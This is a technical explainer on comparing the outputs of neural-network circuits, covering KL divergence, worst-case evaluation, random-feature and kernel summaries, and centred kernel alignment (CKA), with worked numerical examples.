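Suppose there are only two tokens and one circuit returns the logits (2, 0). The table compares this output with three others. The last column gives the cosine similarity after subtracting the average logit.

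| Other circuit's logits | Squared difference | After subtracting the average | KL divergence | Same top answer? | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 10) | 200 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| (6, 0) | 16 | 8 | 0.35 | Yes | 1 |
| (0, 0.2) | 4.04 | 2.42 | 0.41 | No | −1 |

The squared difference from (2, 0) is largest for (12, 10), although both give exactly the same probabilities. Once we subtract each pair's average, it is largest for (6, 0). The KL divergence is largest for (0, 0.2), slightly larger than for (6, 0), and (0, 0.2) is the only one with a different top answer from (2, 0).

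A large vocabulary causes another problem for squared differences. If 50,000 tokens each differ by 0.1, they add 500 to the total. A difference of 10 on the token that matters adds only 100. KL divergence reduces this problem by weighting tokens by their probability:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Tokens with almost no probability under p contribute very little to the KL divergence. Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, therefore recommend Euclidean distance for networks that predict quantities and KL divergence for classifiers.

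KL divergence is asymmetric, as *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) warns. If p is (0.5, 0.5) and q is (0.99, 0.01), then KL(p‖q) is 1.61 but KL(q‖p) is only 0.64. When we compare a circuit with the full model, the model is a natural reference, so its output distribution can serve as p. When we compare two circuits, neither is a natural reference, so it is better to report both directions or their average.

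Top-answer agreement is the easiest measure to interpret. Wu and colleagues define the distance between two classifiers as the probability that their answers differ. If one classifier is always right, this distance is the other's error rate. But the measure doesn't account for confidence, so a classifier that gives two classes probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 counts as agreeing fully with one that gives 0.99 and 0.01, and as disagreeing fully with one that gives 0.49 and 0.51.

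Scale-free measures such as cosine similarity are useful when ablation has weakened a circuit's output without changing its pattern. The functions f and 3f have a cosine similarity of 1, even though their squared distance is 4‖f‖². For two functions rescaled to length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine. Scale does matter for logits, since tripling them makes a model much more confident. A shared constant can also inflate the cosine. If two circuits have logit differences that average 3 and vary around it independently with a variance of 1, their cosine similarity is 0.9. Subtracting each circuit's average over the inputs before taking the cosine gives their correlation, which is zero.

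Measures designed for internal activations are a poor substitute for any of these. Many of them ignore the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary, but each output entry has a fixed meaning. Klabunde and colleagues note that a measure that ignored the order of the outputs would treat two classifiers as equivalent even if each were certain of a different class.

### Rare inputs

Suppose two circuits agree except on one input in a million, where their outputs differ by 10. The expected squared distance is 100 × 0.000001, or 0.0001. A sample of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of missing the exception. The estimated distance and the standard deviation are then both zero, so the confidence interval has zero width. If the sample includes the exception once, the estimate is 0.01, which is 100 times the true value.

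It takes about 3 million inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the exception at least once, and about 100 million to estimate the distance to within about 10%. When a sample contains no disagreements, it is more accurate to report an upper limit on how often they happen. At 95% confidence, that limit is about 3/N for a sample of N inputs, or 3 in 10,000 for a sample of 10,000. It does not limit how large the disagreements are.

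Even a perfect estimate of the average squared difference doesn't distinguish a small difference on every input from a large difference on a few. A value of 0.0001, for example, could come from a harmless difference of 0.01 on every input. It therefore helps to report the largest difference and some high percentiles too.

For some networks, sampling is unnecessary. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from the input distribution and approximates how each layer changes its means, covariances and, for greater accuracy, higher-order statistics. On random ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best methods beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage was larger when estimating the probabilities of rarer events. The paper also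 uses the approach to train one network to match another of a different width, which requires estimating the average difference between their outputs. However, the networks being analysed had random weights and normally distributed inputs, so they were very different from a trained language model reading text.

### Looking for the worst input

Another response is to look for the inputs where two functions differ most. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for three published circuits. Besides IOI, they tested a greater-than circuit, which completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, and a docstring circuit, which fills in the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 input prompts with each of 1,000 prompts used for the ablation, and calculated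 the KL divergence from the full model to the circuit on all million pairs.

They also repeated the test with second prompts that matched the first more closely. For IOI, the second prompt kept the same place and object and changed only the names.

| Circuit | Mean, any second prompt | Maximum, any second prompt | Mean, matched | Maximum, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
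| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |

Matching the prompts reduced the IOI average by almost 90%, but the maximum remained high. When the model is nearly certain of a token, a KL divergence of 8.83 means the circuit gives that token a probability of about 0.00015. In the worst cases with matched prompts, the model predicted the right name, while the circuit confidently predicted the giver's name or a name from the second prompt.

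These were ordinary sentences. The IOI circuit did particularly badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic contexts activate components outside the circuit, but this is a guess, and the dataset contained only eight objects. The docstring circuit often failed when the second prompt had a parameter called "file", which it copied into its answer. The greater-than circuit was much more reliable. Even in its ten worst cases with unmatched prompts, its top answer was the same as the model's.

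The "adversarial" method takes the worst case from a random sample and does not search for a worse one, so the true maximum could be higher. Percentiles are easier to bound. For example, with 1,049 independent samples, the 99.5th percentile of the sample is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. The million pairs were not independent, because each prompt appeared in 1,000 of them, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso conservatively counted them as 1,000 samples.

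More recently, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the search with a proof. It joins a circuit and the full model into one network with a shared input, then uses a neural network verifier to check that their outputs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance for every input in a region. A verifier is a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs. Each region is a small neighbourhood around a real image and contains infinitely many inputs.

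The same circuit search ran twice, once checking circuits on sampled inputs and once using the verifier. The table shows how many of the circuits from the sampling run stayed within tolerance over the whole region. All the circuits from the verifier run did so by construction.

| Image dataset | Sampled circuits within tolerance | Time with sampling | Time with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
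| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The verified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging about 16 neurons on MNIST compared with 13. Neither half of the joined network has to be the full model, so the same approach could compare two circuits. But Hadad and colleagues used small vision networks, and they acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. The guarantee also covers only inputs within each region, so a backdoor triggered by a more visible change to the image could go undetected.

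During continual learning, *InTAct* (2025) uses a kind of bound that takes less compute. It records the range of each activation on earlier tasks, then calculates the most a layer's output could change within those ranges as its weights change. Training penalises this maximum change. The bound applies to one layer at a time and loosens outside the recorded ranges.

### Estimating distance without stored data

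All the sampling methods need inputs, which may be private or too many to store. Benjamin and colleagues kept 1,024 examples from earlier tasks and penalised changes in the network's outputs on them. The penalty prevented forgetting better than retraining on the same examples did. Other researchers have tried to replace the examples with a compact summary of how the outputs respond to changes in the weights.

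The usual approximation assumes that the second network's weights differ only slightly from the first's. If Δθ is the list of weight changes, the distance is roughly ½ΔθᵀGΔθ, where the matrix G measures how sensitive the outputs are to each pair of weights. Elastic Weight Consolidation, a method for preventing forgetting, keeps only the diagonal of such a matrix, which gives one number per weight.

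Dhawan and colleagues found that this approximation could perform poorly even with the full matrix. A network that multiplies its input x by two weights in turn shows why. If both weights rise from 1 to 2, the output changes by 3x, from x to 4x. The approximation adds the separate effects of the two weight changes and predicts a change of only 2x, so it estimates the squared distance as 4E[x²] instead of 9E[x²].

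Their alternative keeps the interactions between layers but simplifies the ReLU units. It treats each unit as a switch that is on with a fixed probability, equal to how often the unit was active in the first network. It then calculates the mean and covariance of the output difference layer by layer, using only those probabilities, both networks' weights, and the mean and covariance of the inputs. The resulting mean and covariance give the expected squared distance. The two-weight example has no ReLUs, so the answer is exact. In continual-learning tests, the method beat earlier data-free approximations and was competitive with methods that stored examples.

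Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) also used the sensitivity matrix in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, but they fine-tuned a version of the network whose outputs are linear in its weights, which makes the quadratic formula for the distance exact. The full matrix has a row and a column for every weight and is far too large to store, so they approximated it with two small matrices per layer. One summarises the layer's inputs, and the other summarises how the final outputs respond to the layer. Developers can share these matrices instead of their data and use them to stop one fine-tuned skill from interfering with another. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (2026) builds on the same approximation.

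These methods suit two checkpoints of one model, or a base model and its fine-tuned version. They suit circuits from separately trained networks much less, because they subtract one network's weights from the other's. Subtraction is impossible for networks A and C, which have different numbers of weights. Even reordering the hidden units of a ReLU network can produce a distance above zero, although it doesn't change the function. Running both networks on the original data, if it is available, avoids the problem.

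## Summarising circuits with random features

Comparing two circuits directly requires running both on the same inputs. This is impossible if two laboratories have each recorded a circuit's outputs on their own private prompts, and it is slow for large collections, since 10,000 circuits form about 50 million pairs. An alternative is to summarise each circuit as a list of perhaps a thousand numbers and compare the lists. Random features, a standard tool in machine learning, offer two ways to do this. The procedure below combines well-established results, but there appears to be no published use of either method on circuits in language models, so it is untested there.

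### Kernels and feature maps

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that scores how alike two inputs are. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) defines it as symmetric, so that k(x, x′) = k(x′, x), and positive semi-definite, which means that the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative for any inputs xᵢ and numbers aᵢ. Any such function equals an inner product φ(x)·φ(x′), where the feature map φ turns an input into a list of numbers.

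For inputs with two entries, the quadratic kernel (x·x′)² has the feature map (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). The inputs (3, 2) and (1, 1) have a dot product of 5, so the kernel gives 25. Their feature vectors are (9, 6√2, 4) and (1, √2, 1), whose inner product is 9 + 12 + 4, also 25.

Other kernels have infinitely many features. A common one is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 for inputs a distance σ apart and 0.01 for inputs 3σ apart. The bandwidth σ sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar.

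### Random features

Standard kernel methods evaluate the kernel on every pair of inputs, so the work grows with the square of the dataset. In 2007, Rahimi and Recht proposed drawing m random functions φ₁, …, φₘ whose averaged products approximate the kernel:

(1/m) Σ φⱼ(x)φⱼ(x′) ≈ k(x, x′)

Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, analyse two versions of the method. For the Gaussian kernel, the better one works as follows:

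1. Draw m/2 random vectors ω, taking each entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/σ².
2. For each ω, use √2·sin(ω·x) and √2·cos(ω·x) as two of the features.
3. Keep the same vectors ω for every input and every circuit.

This works because sin a sin b + cos a cos b = cos(a − b). Each ω therefore contributes cos(ω·(x − x′)), and the average of that cosine over the distribution of ω is exactly the Gaussian kernel. Other kernels that depend only on x − x′ need a different distribution for ω, which comes from the kernel's Fourier transform.

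The approximation has a standard deviation of (1 − k²)/√m. With 1,000 features and two inputs a distance σ apart, the standard deviation is 0.02 and the true kernel value is 0.61. Keeping the error small for all pairs of inputs in a region at once takes more features. Sutherland and Schneider prove a bound on the number needed, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of input dimensions.

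The other version uses features of the form √2·cos(ω·x + b), where b is a random shift. For the Gaussian kernel it is always noisier, with a standard deviation of about 0.026 in the same example. All three software libraries that Sutherland and Schneider checked used this noisier version, and 28 of the first 100 papers to cite Rahimi and Recht did not specify which version they used. Anyone who publishes circuit summaries should state which version they used and release the random vectors, because summaries made with different vectors are not comparable.

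Random features can be neurons as well as waves. Harris (2019), in *Additive function approximation in the brain*, considers neurons of the form h(w·x + b) with random weights and biases. Harris notes that their averaged products also converge to a kernel, so a layer of an untrained network can supply the features.

### Summarising by projection

Suppose a circuit f returns one number, such as a logit difference. The projection summary records how strongly its output goes along with each feature:

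cⱼ = E[f(x)φⱼ(x)]

In practice, we run the circuit f on N inputs, multiply each output by the value of φⱼ at that input, and average to get cⱼ. Repeating this for each of the m features gives m numbers per circuit. To compare f with another circuit g, we square the difference between their values of cⱼ and average over the m features.

Each gap equals E[(f − g)(x)φⱼ(x)]. The square of an average is the average product over two independent draws, x and x′, so the squared gap is E[(f − g)(x) φⱼ(x)φⱼ(x′) (f − g)(x′)]. As m grows, averaging over the features turns φⱼ(x)φⱼ(x′) into the kernel, and the mean squared gap approaches

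E[(f − g)(x) k(x, x′) (f − g)(x′)]

*Kernel Conditional Moment Test via Maximum Moment Restriction* (Muandet, Jitkrittum and Kübler, 2020) uses the same expression to test whether a statistical model's errors average to zero at every input value. When comparing circuits, f − g takes the place of the errors. The paper proves that for a class of kernels that includes the Gaussian, the expression is zero only if those averages are zero with probability 1. So with enough features, a Gaussian projection and the direct distance agree on which circuits are identical on the input distribution.

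The direct squared distance and the kernel distance give different measures of how far apart different circuits are. We can write any kernel as Σ λⱼeⱼ(x)eⱼ(x′), where the functions eⱼ are uncorrelated patterns over the inputs, each with a mean square of 1, and the eigenvalues λⱼ are their weights. If f − g contains an amount aⱼ of each pattern eⱼ, the direct squared distance is Σ aⱼ² and the kernel distance is Σ λⱼaⱼ². The Gaussian kernel has large eigenvalues for smooth patterns and tiny ones for patterns that change quickly from one input to the next.

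The kernel distance can heavily discount differences that vary rapidly with the input. Let x be a standard normal variable and let the bandwidth be 1. If two circuits differ by sin x, their squared distance is 0.43 and their kernel distance is 0.10. If they differ by sin 5x, the squared distance rises slightly to 0.50, but the kernel distance falls to 0.00007. The same eigenvalues determine what a kernel method learns easily. *Mapping Connectomic Structure to Function(s) in Cerebellar-like Networks using Kernel Regression* (2026) explains that such methods need few examples to learn functions made of high-eigenvalue patterns and generalise poorly when the target doesn't match the kernel. When comparing circuits, the discount is helpful if rapid variation is noise, but harmful if the task depends on small changes to the input, such as swapping one name for another.

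Because each cⱼ is an average over the outputs of only one circuit, f and g can run on separate samples, as long as both samples come from the same distribution. Separate samples add noise, however. Two copies of one circuit have a gap of zero on shared inputs, but on separate samples of 1,000 inputs, if the circuit's mean squared output is 1, the expected gap is up to about 0.002. This would hide the sin 5x difference completely. We can remove this upward bias by splitting each sample in half and multiplying the gap from the first halves by the gap from the second halves, but the random error remains.

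We don't need random features to compare a single pair of circuits, since we can average (f − g)(x)k(x, x′)(f − g)(x′) over all pairs of sampled inputs. Muandet and colleagues do this, excluding pairs of an input with itself to avoid bias. In *Kernel Minimum Distance Estimation and Testing with Conditional Moment Restrictions*, Li, Lu and Song (2026) use a similar closed-form average to fit and test models.

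If a circuit returns a full list of logits, its summary needs one cⱼ for each feature-token pair. With 1,000 features and 50,000 tokens, that is 50 million entries. It is more practical to choose a few logit differences, or to compress the logits first with one fixed random matrix.

### Summarising by regression

Regression approximates the circuit by a weighted sum of the features, f(x) ≈ w·φ(x), and keeps the m weights that minimise the mean squared error. It then compares two circuits by

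(w_f − w_g)ᵀ E[φφᵀ] (w_f − w_g)

where E[φφᵀ] is the m-by-m table of the features' average products. Multiplied out, this is E[(w_f·φ − w_g·φ)²], the ordinary squared distance between the two fitted functions, so there is no discount for roughness. Anything that the features can't express stays in the unfitted part, whose root-mean-square size we can call r_f for one circuit and r_g for the other.

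The sizes of the unfitted parts, r_f and r_g, limit how wrong the comparison can be. In a least-squares fit, the unfitted part is uncorrelated with every feature, so the true squared distance is the fitted one plus an amount between (r_f − r_g)² and (r_f + r_g)². For example, if the fitted squared distance is 0.25, r_f is 0.1 and r_g is 0.2, the true value lies between 0.26 and 0.34. If r_f and r_g are both 0.7 instead, it lies between 0.25 and 2.21, and we learn little from the comparison. These limits assume exact averages, so they are approximate with real samples, and we should measure the unfitted parts on inputs not used in the fit.

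The two summaries are closely related, because the best regression weights are w = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹c, which is the projection vector c corrected for overlap between features. When features are nearly duplicates, this correction magnifies noise. The usual remedy is ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on large weights. Nelsen and Stuart (2020), in *The Random Feature Model for Input-Output Maps Between Banach Spaces*, show that ridge regression is equivalent to a kernel method restricted to functions that can be built from the chosen features. Their version also handles outputs that are vectors or whole functions. They note that a thousand weights or fewer often suffice, although their application is approximating solutions of physics equations, which are often smooth.

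*Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* (2016) proves that, under standard assumptions, random features match the error rate of the exact kernel method on n examples when the number of features, m, is proportional to √n·log n. For 10,000 inputs, √n·log n is about 920, though the constant multiplying it depends on the problem.

Random features that match the exact kernel method will still fit a circuit badly if that method does, and circuits contain parts that random features fit badly. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) proves that, for a large class of random features, some single ReLU neurons cannot be approximated well unless the number of features or the size of their weights grows exponentially with the input dimension. A circuit that reads a residual stream with hundreds of dimensions could contain such a neuron,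 and adding a few thousand features would then hardly reduce the error.

When the fit is good, regression lets us compare the same two circuits on a new input distribution without running either again, which projection doesn't allow. The regression weights describe a function, so we only need to recalculate E[φφᵀ] for the new inputs. The comparison is reliable only if those inputs resemble the ones used for the fit.

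### When a summary is worth having

Neither summary reduces the number of forward passes, since every circuit still has to run on enough inputs to estimate the numbers in its summary. When two circuits can share inputs, the direct average is simpler and doesn't depend on a kernel. Random features are worth considering mainly when the samples can't be paired.

An easier way to shorten the comparison for a large collection of circuits is to list each circuit's outputs on the same N inputs, then multiply every list by the same matrix of random normal numbers. The matrix has fewer rows than columns, so each product is a shorter list. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that, with high probability, this preserves every distance in the collection to within a chosen percentage. The required length grows with the logarithm of the number of circuits, so going from 100 circuits to 10,000 only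 doubles it. Unlike the kernel projection, this method preserves the direct distance, including differences that vary quickly.

In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 305 whole language models. They gave each model 600 prompts from six benchmarks, converted every response into a vector with the same sentence encoder, joined the vectors end to end, and shortened the result by random projection. They tested these summaries on 83 pairs of models with a documented relationship, such as a base model and its fine-tuned version, and 83 random pairs. A classifier trained on the summaries told the related pairs from the random ones with about 92% accuracy, compared with 74% for an earlier method. Each test set held only about 33 pairs, though the results were averaged over five random seeds.

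The choice of prompts also mattered somewhat. Distances from two separate sets of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.78, which leaves about 40% of the variation in one set of distances unexplained by the other. Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the structure doesn't depend on the sampled data. The experiment also tested whether models were related, which is easier than measuring how differently they behave. The distance is a poor guide to how much training a model has received. Fine-tuning one model on ten mathematics examples moved its summary by 0.69, and using 10,000 examples moved it by only 0.80.

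A related approach compares models by the probabilities they assign to a fixed set of texts. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) represents each model as a vector of the logarithms of these probabilities, and shows that squared distances between the vectors, after suitable centring, approximate KL divergence. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) extends this to checkpoints and compressed models, using 10,000 texts. In principle, the method would work for any circuit that returns a full probability distribution, although both papers study complete models.

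For very large collections, even comparing short lists pair by pair may take too long. Locality-sensitive hashing assigns each item to a numbered bucket so that similar items usually land in the same one, and a search then checks only that bucket. Shand and Becker (2020), in *Locality-sensitive hashing in function spaces*, extend this from vectors to functions. They turn a function into a vector, using either its projections onto a fixed set of basis functions or its values at a sample of inputs. They then multiply the vector's entries by random normal numbers, add up the products, and round the result to get the bucket number. *Locality Sensitive Hashing for Efficient Similar Polygon Retrieval* (2021) uses a simpler hash that evaluates each function at a single random input. Shand and Becker apply their method to comparing probability distributions, and mention comparing the features that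 neurons learn as another possible application.

### A failure on four inputs

An unsuitable kernel can make two very different circuits look identical. Let x₁ and x₂ each be −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and compare f = x₁·x₂ with g = 0. Their outputs differ by 1 on every input, so the squared distance between them is 1.

Suppose we now summarise f and g by projecting them onto linear random features, φⱼ(x) = aⱼ·x, where aⱼ is a random vector. Multiplying f by x₁ gives x₁²x₂ = x₂, which averages to zero. Multiplying f by x₂ gives x₁, which also averages to zero. Every cⱼ is a combination of these two averages, so f has the same summary as g, however many features we draw.

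The quadratic kernel avoids this problem. On these inputs, (x·x′)² simplifies to 2 + 2x₁x₂x₁′x₂′, and the kernel distance between f and g is 2. Suitable random features are the products (a·x)(b·x), where the entries of a and b are independent random signs. *Random Feature Maps for Dot Product Kernels* (2012) is about kernels that depend only on x·x′.

But the quadratic kernel has its own gap, as the next table shows. Each row gives a possible form of f − g, and each form has a direct squared distance of 1.

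| f − g | x·x′ | (x·x′)² | (1 + x·x′)² | Gaussian, σ = 1 | Gaussian, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.037 |
| x₁·x₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.0015 |
| 1 (constant) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

The quadratic kernel gives a distance of zero between circuits that differ by x₁. Adding 1 before squaring fixes this. The Gaussian kernel detects all three differences, but with a bandwidth of 5, its score for the constant difference is more than 600 times its score for x₁·x₂. The table shows that kernel distances have no natural scale, so values from different kernels are not comparable.

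Regression on linear features would also give both functions the same weights, all zero, but it would show that 100% of f was unfitted. A projection doesn't show this unless we add a check, and the simplest is to store the circuit's mean squared output beside its summary. Here the mean squared output would be 1, even though the summary is all zeros.

Nonlinear features can still miss interactions between inputs. Harris shows that if each random neuron receives only one input, the features can represent only functions of the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), which exclude x₁·x₂. Neurons that receive two inputs each can also represent interactions between pairs. The same limit would apply to text if we computed features separately at each token position and added them up. In the copying task used by Makou and colleagues, the right answer depends on matching tokens at different positions, so these features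 could miss the behaviour we want to compare.

### Choosing the features

The Gaussian kernel is a reasonable default because it detects every difference in the limit of many features, though any finite list of features can still miss some. Muandet and colleagues make the same point about statistical tests, noting that a test of a fixed, finite set of conditions cannot detect every possible departure from a model.

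A common rule, which they also follow, is to set the bandwidth σ to the median distance between inputs, so that a typical pair scores about 0.61. This can go wrong for circuit prompts. If a dataset contains many sentence templates, the median mostly reflects differences between templates, so two prompts that share a template and differ in one name may score close to 1 even though the right answer changes.

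A smaller bandwidth reduces the discount. In the earlier example with sin x and sin 5x, reducing σ from 1 to 0.2 makes the two kernel distances almost equal, at about 0.043. But if σ is too small, the kernel is close to zero for nearly every pair of different inputs. The kernel distance then shrinks towards zero, and sampling noise can be larger than the distance itself.

Several checks can expose a bad choice:

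- Draw new random features and recompute the summaries. If the ranking of circuit pairs changes, m is too small.
- Halve and double the bandwidth. A ranking that holds at only one bandwidth says more about the kernel than about the circuits.
- Measure a few dozen pairs directly on shared inputs, including some that are known to behave differently. A kernel distance near zero for one of those pairs is strong evidence against the kernel.
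- For regression, look at the unfitted part on new inputs.

The direct measurements are the most informative of these checks, because a summary can be perfectly stable and still produce the same list for x₁·x₂ as for the zero function. If the two laboratories can't share inputs because their data is private, they could make these measurements on a small public set of prompts.

### Features for text

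The formulas only work if φⱼ(x) means the same thing for both circuits, so the features must come from something the circuits share. Two circuits in the same model can use that model's activations at a layer before either circuit begins. Circuits in different models can't, because the models' activations have different coordinates and often different lengths. Token IDs don't work either if the tokenisers differ. That leaves the text itself, or the output of a separate encoder applied to the same text for both circuits.

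Related work has found shared units of this kind. *ABLE* (2026) measures how much each part of a prompt influences a model, adds up the scores by word so that models with different tokenisers can be compared, and shortens the resulting list of about 100,000 numbers by random projection. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) is closer to the method described here because it computes random Fourier features of inputs and generated outputs together, but it uses them to reweight a model's outputs, not to compare circuits.

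A general-purpose sentence encoder, though convenient, could hide the differences between circuits that matter. In the sentence about Mary and John going to the store, the right answer is "Mary", but if Mary gives the apple, it becomes "John". The two versions are about almost the same thing, so an encoder trained to capture meaning may give them nearly identical vectors. Suppose circuit f always picks the right name and circuit g always picks "Mary". Their outputs, measured as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", may agree on the first sentence and differ greatly on the second. A third circuit h could have a higher logit difference than f on the first sentence and a lower one on the second, by equal amounts. If the features of the two sentences are almost the same, the errors of h almost cancel in every cⱼ, and its summary almost matches that of f. Features that record which name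 appears twice would distinguish the two sentences.

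## Comparing circuits with kernels when their outputs do not line up

The measures so far require two circuits' outputs to correspond entry for entry. The outputs of circuits that write to the inside of a model often don't. If one circuit adds a vector of 512 entries to its model's residual stream and another adds a vector of 768 to a different model's, we cannot subtract one output from the other. Even when the widths match, entry 7 in one model has no particular relation to entry 7 in the other. We can still run both circuits on the same inputs and compare how each circuit's outputs for different inputs relate to one another. If the outputs do correspond but the circuits ran on different inputs, we can compare the distributions of their input-output pairs instead.

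### Gram matrices

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring the similarity between every pair of examples within each network, then comparing the two sets of similarities. Each set forms a Gram matrix, which has n rows and n columns for n inputs, however many numbers the circuit returns. The kernel here scores pairs of outputs from the same circuit, whereas the random-feature summaries used a kernel to score pairs of inputs.

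Suppose circuit f returns 1, 2 and 6 on three inputs. Subtracting the average leaves −2, −1 and 3. With the dot product as the kernel, the Gram matrix is:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 4 | 2 | −6 |
| Input 2 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Input 3 | −6 | −3 | 9 |

Circuit g returns two numbers per input: (3, 4), (6, 8) and (18, 24). After we subtract the average of each column, its Gram matrix is 25 times the one above. The two circuits' outputs have different widths but the same pattern of similarities.

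### Deriving linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) turns this comparison into a score from 0 to 1. The linear version, which uses the dot product, works as follows:

1. Run both circuits on the same n inputs and stack their outputs into matrices X and Y, with one row per input.
2. Centre the outputs by subtracting each column's average, so that a constant added to every output has no effect.
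3. Compute the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.
4. Multiply K and L entry by entry and add up the products.
5. Divide by the lengths of K and L, treating each matrix as one long vector.

The result is the cosine similarity between the two centred Gram matrices. The sum in step 4 equals tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Reordering the product gives tr(YᵀXXᵀY), which is the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX. If ‖·‖ means the square root of such a sum, then

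CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

This form avoids building the n-by-n matrices. It also shows what the score measures, since each entry of YᵀX is proportional to the covariance between an output of one circuit and an output of the other.

The Gram matrices of f and g are proportional, so their CKA is 1. A third circuit that returns 0, 3 and 3 has centred outputs of −2, 1 and 1. The products of matching entries in its Gram matrix and that of f add up to 36, and the matrices have lengths 6 and 14, so the CKA is 36/84, or 0.43. When both circuits return a single number, as here, CKA is their squared correlation.

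### What CKA ignores

Rotating or reflecting a circuit's outputs replaces X with XQ, where QQᵀ is the identity matrix. The Gram matrix becomes XQQᵀXᵀ, which equals XXᵀ, so CKA doesn't change. Reordering the outputs is a special case of this. Multiplying all the outputs by one constant also has no effect, because step 5 divides it out.

Stretching some output directions more than others changes CKA. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity, partly to avoid the problem described earlier with measures that ignore every invertible linear transformation. Networks trained from different random weights also tend to share their directions of largest variation, and a measure that ignored stretching would discard that information.

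The next table compares f = x₁ with several other functions, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables.

| g | Squared distance from f | Linear CKA with f |
|---|---|---|
| −x₁ | 4 | 1 |
| 3x₁ + 5 | 29 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/√2 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 2 | 0 |
| x₁² | 4 | 0 |

For g = −x₁, the difference f − g is 2x₁, whose average square is 4. The correlation between f and g is −1, so their CKA is 1. The function x₁² is just as far from f, but its CKA with f is 0 because it is uncorrelated with x₁.

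Whether −x₁ should count as the same as x₁ depends on how the output is used. Inside two separately trained models, the sign is usually arbitrary, because the next layer can reverse it by changing the signs of its weights. A measure that treated the two as different would then reflect an arbitrary result of training. But if the output is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", f chooses Mary exactly when g chooses John, so they disagree on every input even though their CKA is 1.

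The same problem can arise with two circuits in one model. Both write to the same residual stream, and later layers read particular directions in it, so rotating one circuit's output could change the model's answer. The entries of the two outputs already correspond, so the ordinary functional distance is a better choice.

### How far to trust the score

CKA became popular because it passed a simple test that other measures failed. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image classifier from different random weights. For each layer in one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was in the same position.

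| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 80.6–99.3%, depending on bandwidth |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| The sum in step 4 without the division | 22.2% |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | 1.4–10.6% |

CCA finds the combinations of neurons in each network that correlate most strongly, regardless of how much those combinations vary. It did badly on this test, but every measure did reasonably well when the researchers repeated the test on transformers. The test shows only that CKA can rank layers within similar networks, not that a CKA score of 0.8 means two circuits do the same thing.

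The ordinary formula for CKA overstates similarity when outputs have many dimensions and there are few inputs. If two circuits return unrelated normal random numbers in d dimensions, their CKA on n inputs is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,000 dimensions, that is 0.91 for 100 inputs and 0.09 for 10,000.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found this inflation in methods that use CKA to tell whether one language model derives from another. It attributes the inflation to the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which contains each input's similarity to itself and dominates the other entries. Debiased CKA, which removes those terms and adjusts the centring to match, largely eliminated the false similarity. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a debiased score near zero means no more agreement than chance, and small samples can produce slightly negative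 scores.

The correction can fail if we sample neurons as well as inputs. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the usual debiased score can become arbitrarily small in this case, even for perfectly aligned systems, and offers an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling. The problem mainly affects brain recordings, which capture only a fraction of the neurons. With a circuit, we can normally record every output.

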